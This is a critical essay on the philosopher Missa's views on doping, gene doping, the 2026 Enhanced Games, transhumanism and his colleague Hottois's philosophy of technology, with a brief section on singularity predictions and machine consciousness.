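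Se-Jin Lee had earlier disabled the mouse gene for myostatin, a protein that limits muscle growth, and H. Lee Sweeney had engineered mice to produce more of the growth factor IGF-1. The mice in both experiments grew larger muscles, and athletes then contacted both researchers wanting the same for themselves. Sweeney says that an American football coach and a wrestling coach were each ready to have a whole team treated. A German coach tried to get Repoxygen, a gene therapy intended to make muscle cells produce EPO.

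In 2013 Missa thought that such techniques were about to arrive in sport. The demand he describes is real, but modifying a mouse's genes is some way from developing a treatment that works in an adult athlete, and he admits that nobody knew whether any attempt had succeeded. He also wrote that no validated blood or urine test could detect gene doping, so officials would need to take a muscle sample. WADA had been funding research into such tests since 2003, and his statement applies only to the time he made it.

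The same caution applies to a claim Missa takes from Ted Friedmann, a gene-therapy specialist. Friedmann told the American president's bioethics council in 2002 that, according to surveys, most athletes would give up 20 years of life for a guaranteed gold medal. Missa repeats this in 2013 and 2015 without identifying the surveys. The claim is weak support for a prediction in any case, because the offer is hypothetical and athletes lose nothing by saying yes.

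### The Enhanced Games

The Enhanced Games, a competition in which athletes could dope openly, took place in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026. Its backers included the investor Peter Thiel and Donald Trump Jr, and it covered swimming, weightlifting and athletics. Bourg reported before the event that athletes could use any drug that doctors may legally prescribe in the United States, at any dose, with medical checks before and afterwards. The organisers offered $250,000 for a win and up to $1 million for a world record. The Council of Europe, whose anti-doping convention Missa criticises along with WADA, had already condemned the project. Its *Déclaration du Président du Groupe de suivi de la Convention* (2025) accuses the Games of undermining health, equal opportunity and the spirit of sport.

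*Inside the Enhanced Games* (Farrant, 2026) reports that 91% of competitors used testosterone and 79% used growth hormone. The results were still poor. Only one of the more than 40 athletes beat a world record, according to Outlook India's *Enhanced Games 2026 In Pics* (2026). The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev finished the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds under the record. He wore a suit that ordinary competitions ban, so it is impossible to tell how much the drugs contributed. Fred Kerley had predicted that Usain Bolt's 100-metre record of 9.58 seconds would be broken, but he won in 9.97, according to 2 News' *Enhanced Games* (2026). The Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* (2026) reported that three athletes who said they were clean also won events.

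This seems to weaken the claim that drugs decide who wins, though one evening with some forty athletes is a small test. It weakens Missa's view of records less, because if doped athletes set some of the existing ones, as he believes, doped challengers start with no advantage over those athletes. There was also no sign of the genetic techniques he expected, but the rule about prescribable drugs would probably have excluded them. It is too early to learn much about the effects on health, since the harm from steroids may take years to appear.

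The prize money raises the question of consent again. Byron Hyde's essay *The Enhanced Games Are Paying Athletes Well* (2026) contrasts the organisers' finances with their talk of athletic freedom. Kagan Ducker, an exercise scientist at Curtin University, called it deeply unethical to offer such sums to athletes who earn little from sport.

The Games are not quite what Missa had proposed, either, because medical control means little without a limit on doses. Andy Miah, who contributed to the 2009 collection and whose criticism of anti-doping policy Missa cites, writes in *Why did The Enhanced Games flop?* that the event does not match his own arguments.

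Missa commented in an interview with *Le Figaro*. In *La gloire ou la vie ?*, Quantin (2026) reports his arguments against the ban but no verdict on the Games themselves, and wrongly calls him Swiss. Missa repeated that scandals show that fairness is unattainable, and that concern for athletes' health is hard to take seriously in sports such as boxing, alpine skiing and cycling, where riders descend mountain passes at 90 kilometres an hour. Quantin objects that it is absurd to risk one's life for a performance that has no point beyond itself. This objection applies to dangerous sport as much as to doping, and Missa could accept it without changing his mind about the ban.

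In Quantin's account, the skier Bode Miller asked whether a drug that improved his concentration at 150 kilometres an hour would not make him safer. It might well, and a ban that treats such a drug like a dangerous one is hard to justify on health grounds. But the example supports an exception only for drugs that reduce the risk of the sport itself, and testosterone and growth hormone, which most of the athletes in Las Vegas took, do not obviously do that.

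## Transhumanism and the future of the human being

In the 2013 article that describes the modified mice, Missa builds on his expectations for gene doping to argue that technology will almost inevitably change the human being. He had presented the text in Bogotá in August 2012 at a seminar on bioethics and biodiversity, which explains the word "biodiversity" in its title. He uses the word to mean variety that people might one day create artificially within the human species, but he hardly returns to this idea after the introduction. Most of the article is about transhumanism and whether anyone could stop the changes that transhumanists want.

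### From Condorcet to the transhumanists

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the movement's main academic defenders, presents transhumanism as a continuation of Enlightenment humanism. Missa traces this claim to the last pages of Condorcet's *Esquisse*, a history of human progress. Condorcet concluded that humanity could perfect itself without limit. He admitted that he had assumed people's natural faculties would stay the same, and asked how much more they could hope for if those faculties could improve too. For Missa, this question raises the possibility of extending life and improving the species physically, intellectually and morally.

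Missa names three other ancestors of transhumanism. Francis Bacon wanted to increase human power through scientific knowledge, Descartes hoped to master nature, and Francis Galton proposed to improve human heredity through eugenics. Missa calls the outlook that grew from these sources "Promethean progressivism". He also finds it among communists who wanted to create a New Man and among the eugenicists of the 1920s and 1930s.

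The link with Condorcet is the most convincing, because Bostrom claims it himself and Condorcet asked the question that transhumanists try to answer. In the other cases, Missa shows a shared ambition but doesn't show that transhumanists took it from these writers. The eugenicists also fit badly with a later part of the article, where Missa rejects some critics' comparison of transhumanism with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Huxley imagined a totalitarian state that practised eugenics, whereas transhumanists bet that people will freely choose to enhance themselves. The same difference would separate transhumanists from any eugenicist who wanted the state to decide.

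Missa dates the transhumanist movement to the 1960s and to libertarian thinkers such as F. M. Esfandiary, who called himself FM-2030. It became more academic after Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. With some irony, Missa lists its promises, from better health to "unspeakable" happiness. He calls transhumanism a utopia and a religion of progress whose followers treat technical advance as dogma.

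### Three camps

Missa divides the debate over enhancement into three camps, a division he calls schematic. Bioconservatives such as Leon Kass, Jürgen Habermas, Michael Sandel and Francis Fukuyama worry about health and social justice, but their main objection is that enhancement endangers human nature and dignity. Liberals such as Jonathan Glover, Ronald Dworkin and John Harris leave the decision largely to the individual, as long as it harms nobody else, and don't share the transhumanists' utopian hopes. Transhumanists encourage people to change themselves and accept that this may one day produce a posthuman. Bostrom, among them, wants wide access to the technologies. He also defends a "morphological" freedom to change one's own body and a reproductive freedom for parents to use genetic design.

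This scheme combines the question of whether people should be free to enhance themselves, on which liberals and transhumanists mostly agree, with the question of whether it would be good if they did. Missa also deals only briefly with the bioconservatives, saying that fear dominates among them. This describes their mood but doesn't answer their argument about human nature.

A dispute over moral enhancement, the use of biomedical means to make people behave better, shows where the scheme fails. Goffi (2015), in *À propos du moral enhancement*, describes how Julian Savulescu, whom Missa classes as a transhumanist, came to defend it with Ingmar Persson. They argued that it is easier to do great harm than equally great good, and that faster scientific progress would let a few malicious people kill very large numbers. They wanted any safe and effective moral enhancement to be compulsory. Harris,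 whom Missa classes as a liberal and who keenly supports most other enhancements, objected strongly because he thought they misunderstood the role of freedom in morality.

In this dispute, the transhumanist is afraid and would override individual choice, while the liberal defends it. Missa's scheme remains a useful first guide, but one cannot safely infer a thinker's view of a particular technique from their camp.

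Missa doesn't place himself in any of the three camps. His proposal to allow some doping under medical control is closest to the liberal position, and the liberal camp is the only one he describes without mentioning fear or faith.

### Modified humans or intelligent machines

According to Missa, transhumanists see two routes to the posthuman, which they may combine. One is biological and uses genetics, neuroscience and related techniques to change the human body directly. The other is to build machines with feelings and consciousness that could succeed us.

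Missa covers the machine route in less than a page, mostly by quoting Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In 1983 Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He called this moment a "singularity" because nobody could understand the world beyond it. Ten years later, he wrote that the means to create such intelligences would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Missa gives one sentence to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the exponential growth of technology to lead to a singularity. He doesn't examine either man's prediction. The machine route falls outside the rest of his argument because it replaces human beings without transforming them.

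Missa has since written a little more about AI. In *Gilbert Hottois y "Species Technica"* (2021), he describes robots and AI systems as artefacts that so far lack consciousness. He argues that they cannot be persons without self-awareness, and so do not qualify for the citizenship that the transhumanist James Hughes would like to give them. In a 2023 chapter for Lassalas and Borges's *Ce que le cinéma dit (ou ne dit pas) de la bioéthique*, a collection on film, law and bioethics, he called hypotheses about a singularity highly speculative and wrote that no empirical data supported the imminent creation of an artificial consciousness or a superintelligence.

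Vinge's thirty-year forecast ran out that year. But consciousness and superintelligence should be treated separately, since a machine might surpass people at every intellectual task without feeling anything. AI has advanced so quickly since 2023 that Missa's remark about superintelligence is not a reliable description of the evidence in 2026. His remark about consciousness is less dated, partly because people disagree about what would count as evidence.

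The same chapter deals with uses of AI that don't require consciousness. Missa thinks that artefacts could already become companions, citing CIMON 2, a spherical robot that joined the International Space Station in 2019 to relieve astronauts' loneliness. He also warns that AI and bioengineering give states new means of surveillance and repression. His chapter on the ethics of AI appeared the following year, so the subject may have become more important to him since 2013.

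### Is the transformation inevitable?

Missa's argument that enhancement is inevitable concerns biological methods. He cites the writer Gregory Stock, who expects in vitro fertilisation, gene therapy and artificial chromosomes to lead to a technology for choosing children's genes. Doctors would perfect it on the sick, and healthy people would then want it. Missa uses sport as an example. The gene-therapy specialist Ted Friedmann thinks athletes will inevitably use genetic enhancement because they are young, take risks, face financial and patriotic pressure to win, already use drugs and know about the new techniques. Missa concludes that elite sport has a kind of technological destiny, and he extends this idea to every other field of enhancement medicine, including the fight against ageing, changes to cognition and the modification of embryos.

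He gives no separate argument for this extension, and it is the weakest step. Athletes compete, and a tiny advantage can decide a race, so each one who dopes gives the others a reason to do the same. Most of medicine doesn't work this way. If one person slows his ageing and lives to 110, his longer life doesn't disadvantage neighbours who decline the treatment. Exams are closer to sport, and Missa cites a 2008 poll in *Nature* as evidence that students at American universities commonly took drugs to improve their results. Parents might also feel pressure to choose their children's genes if they feared that other children would get ahead. The argument from sport therefore applies only to the parts of medicine where people gain by outdoing each other.

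Missa also relies on H. Lee Sweeney, who reasons in the opposite direction, from medicine to sport. Sweeney told the American president's bioethics council in 2002 that if a treatment kept people's muscles strong in old age at no risk, the public would accept it and sports authorities would have to adapt. He thus starts from the general acceptance that Missa needs to prove. Sweeney also assumed that the change would not be inherited. Strong old people whose children inherit ordinary genes are still human, so even widespread enhancement might not produce the deeper transformation Missa has in mind.

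Missa has better evidence in a later case, which he mentioned in 2021 and again in 2023. In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui modified human embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, three years after an international summit in Washington had discussed the ethics of such editing. The case shows that a determined scientist can go ahead despite colleagues' doubts. But changing the human species would require many parents and clinics to do the same over several generations.

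Missa's argument also poses a problem for his defence of transhumanism against the comparison with Huxley. The more enhancement spreads through competition, as in his account of cycling, the less freely people choose it. He repeats the defence almost unchanged in 2021 and 2023 without addressing the problem.

A second difficulty is that Missa seems to contradict himself on the article's last page. He writes that the future is impossible to anticipate, and that nobody can say whether the transhumanists' dream, which is the bioconservatives' nightmare, will come true. He then writes that the transformation of humans by technoscience feels almost inescapable.

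Missa could reply that, over a long enough time scale, we can be fairly sure humans won't stay as they are, even if we have no idea what will follow them. He begins the article with the five mass extinctions of the last 440 million years, in which 60 to 90% of species disappeared. He could add that no one can refuse the change on everyone's behalf, because it would come from countless separate decisions by patients, parents and researchers.

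This reply makes the two statements consistent, but it leaves only the very weak prediction that humans will change somehow, at some time. That doesn't help a parliament decide whether to allow the editing of embryos, and it gives no reason to expect the change to come from technology. In his introduction, Missa quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson, who thought that humanity would be able to choose a new evolutionary direction within decades if it wished, which implies that it could also decline. Missa also warns against neglecting the dangers of enhancement, especially if it leads to the self-directed evolution that transhumanists want, and this warning makes sense only if people still have some influence over the result.

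### Hottois and the very distant future

The idea that nobody can anticipate the future comes from Hottois. Missa ends the 2013 article with Hottois's "black transcendence", a metaphor for a future that is open without limit and completely opaque. It is opaque because techniques will shape it, and no language or symbol can show in advance what they will do. Hottois called this idea the "cosmic wall" in his thesis and renamed it "black transcendence" in 1984.

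The phrase does not appear in the 2022 eulogy, but Missa explains the reasoning behind it there. It is already hard to foresee the inventions that will follow from present science. Later inventions will depend on knowledge that doesn't exist yet, so it makes little sense to predict their effects. Hottois applied this reasoning to humanity. He thought that a "techno-evolution" was succeeding biological evolution, and that humans were a *species technica*, a technical species with no fixed nature. In his view, life in the distant posthuman future will differ from us as much as we differ from the life forms of the Palaeozoic, which ended about 250 million years ago.

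Hottois therefore thought it naive of the futurist Alvin Toffler to ask humanity to take conscious charge of its evolution, because people would have to know beforehand what each experiment on human beings would produce. In his article, Missa worries about whether anyone can prevent the change. Hottois's position was more radical, because he also doubted that anyone could direct it.

In an obituary that draws on her interviews with Hottois, Boladeras (2021) writes that he first preferred "abhuman" to "transhuman" and "posthuman" because it seemed to involve fewer value judgements. He said he had introduced all three words himself, having found none of them in the philosophy of the time. She also quotes his suggestion that several different forms of life might develop from the human species. Missa introduces this idea of human biodiversity in 2013 but does not pursue it.

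### A modest transhumanism

Missa describes Hottois as a transhumanist philosopher from adolescence until his death. He relies mainly on a late statement in which Hottois calls the ethically aware use of technology on human beings the best long-term bet for the species and its descendants. Missa contrasts this view with that of people who expect results soon and so turn transhumanism into a militant utopia. He thinks transhumanism should be modest and prudent because research is laborious and its results are provisional.

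Hottois's writings support this description of his late position. *Esquisse d'une caractérisation philosophique du transhumanisme* (Hottois, 2015) rejects short-term prophecy and catalogues of future inventions, and treats transhumanism as a philosophy centred on technology and evolution. *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme* (Hottois, 2013) focuses on the ethical, social and political objections of people who basically share the transhumanist spirit. A review in *La Vie des idées* (2018) of his last book on the subject calls his approach deflationary and contrasts it with earlier French books that were very hostile to the movement.

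It is harder to accept that Hottois was a transhumanist all his life. In 2001 he was preparing to publish *Species Technica*, a science-fiction novel he had written in about two weeks in 1981. Missa emailed him questions about the novel, including one about transhumanism, and Hottois answered that he had not known the movement existed. Missa tells this story in 2021 and 2023 but not in the eulogy, and thinks his question probably revived Hottois's interest in the subject. Hottois had theorised the technical transformation of humans since the 1970s, but that is different from supporting it.

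The novel is ambiguous. Its hero, the philosopher André Gillian, cautiously favours research on surpassing the human. He then discovers that a secret network of scientists has taken his son's brain to build a cyborg meant to succeed humanity. He tries to destroy the creature, and his captors drive him insane. Missa shows that Gillian's opinions closely match those of Hottois, but Gillian turns against the experiment, so the novel is weak evidence of enthusiasm for it.

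Hottois's bet also seems to conflict with black transcendence, since it is unclear how anyone can call an option the best if its results are wholly unforeseeable. He gave part of an answer in his second book of 1984. As Missa reports in 2021, Hottois distinguished between trying everything, preserving humans as nature made them, and trying some things according to criteria. He preferred the last, and his main criterion was to preserve people's sense that human beings have value. Applying this criterion requires foresight only about the next step, and it gives his bioethics a limit that pragmatic consensus alone does not provide. However, small steps that are each harmless to this sense of human value could still destroy it together.

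Missa's own view is more reserved. In the printed version of their 2001 exchange, Hottois says that Missa had found the transhumanists somewhat simplistic and naively optimistic. Hottois made up many of the questions in that text, but Missa confirms that he asked the one about transhumanism, and the criticism fits what he wrote in 2013. Missa himself does not call the transformation of humans the best bet in any of these texts.

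Missa and Hottois do agree on the pace of change. In 2021 Missa attributed to Hottois the idea that the biological transformation of humans will be slow, subject to trial and error, and inherently unpredictable, and in his chapter for Lassalas and Borges he stated it as his own opinion in almost the same words. This is a clear change of emphasis from 2013, when he thought genetic enhancement was about to arrive in sport.

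Not everyone finds Hottois's transhumanism modest. Lavoisier's *Gilbert Hottois et l'ontologie humaine*, a bookseller's summary of a critical study, presents transhumanism as an absolute peril and calls for political regulation to preserve the "idea of man". It places Hottois's transhumanism in a second phase of his career, whereas Missa sees one continuous theme throughout it. The demand for regulation fairly challenges any claim of inevitability, but it depends on a fixed idea of the human, which Hottois rejected from the start.

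### The encyclopaedia and later work

Missa's largest work on transhumanism is the *Encyclopédie du trans/posthumanisme* (Vrin, 2015), which he edited with Hottois and Laurence Perbal. The subtitle, *L'humain et ses préfixes*, refers to words such as transhuman, posthuman and abhuman. According to Blackwell's, its three parts cover philosophical and ethical questions, scientific and biomedical techniques, and science fiction. The book deals with all material means of improving people's physical, cognitive or emotional abilities.

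Hottois had a reason for giving science fiction a third of the plan. Borrowing a phrase from Wittgenstein, he complained that philosophers live on a one-sided diet of examples, and he thought that *Brave New World* had too much influence on writers such as Habermas and Fukuyama. He offered Robert Reed's novel *Black Milk* as an alternative. In it, genetically improved children spend their time building a treehouse and feel no different from other children. The story is a useful counterexample to the assumption that enhancement must lead to tyranny, but neither novel shows how real enhanced children would fare.

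The encyclopaedia seems to have attracted less comment than Hottois's own *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes*, published in 2017 and reviewed in a Quebec journal by Randriamananjanahary (2018). La Vie des idées mentions the encyclopaedia as one of two works that preceded that book, and says that transhumanism had until then received little properly philosophical analysis. This suggests there was a gap for such a reference work to fill.

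Missa's recent texts on Hottois overlap a good deal. The 2021 article grew out of a memorial lecture he prepared for Bogotá in 2019, and the 2023 chapter reuses long passages from it. He has also worked on transhumanism with African philosophers and students. In November 2022 he contributed to *Njoh Mouelle et le transhumanisme en Afrique*, a collection on the Cameroonian philosopher Ebénézer Njoh Mouelle (Missa, 2022). He also supervised the doctoral thesis of Ngaketcha Njafang (2021), *Edition du génome humain*, on whether the gene-editing technique CRISPR opens a transhumanist perspective.
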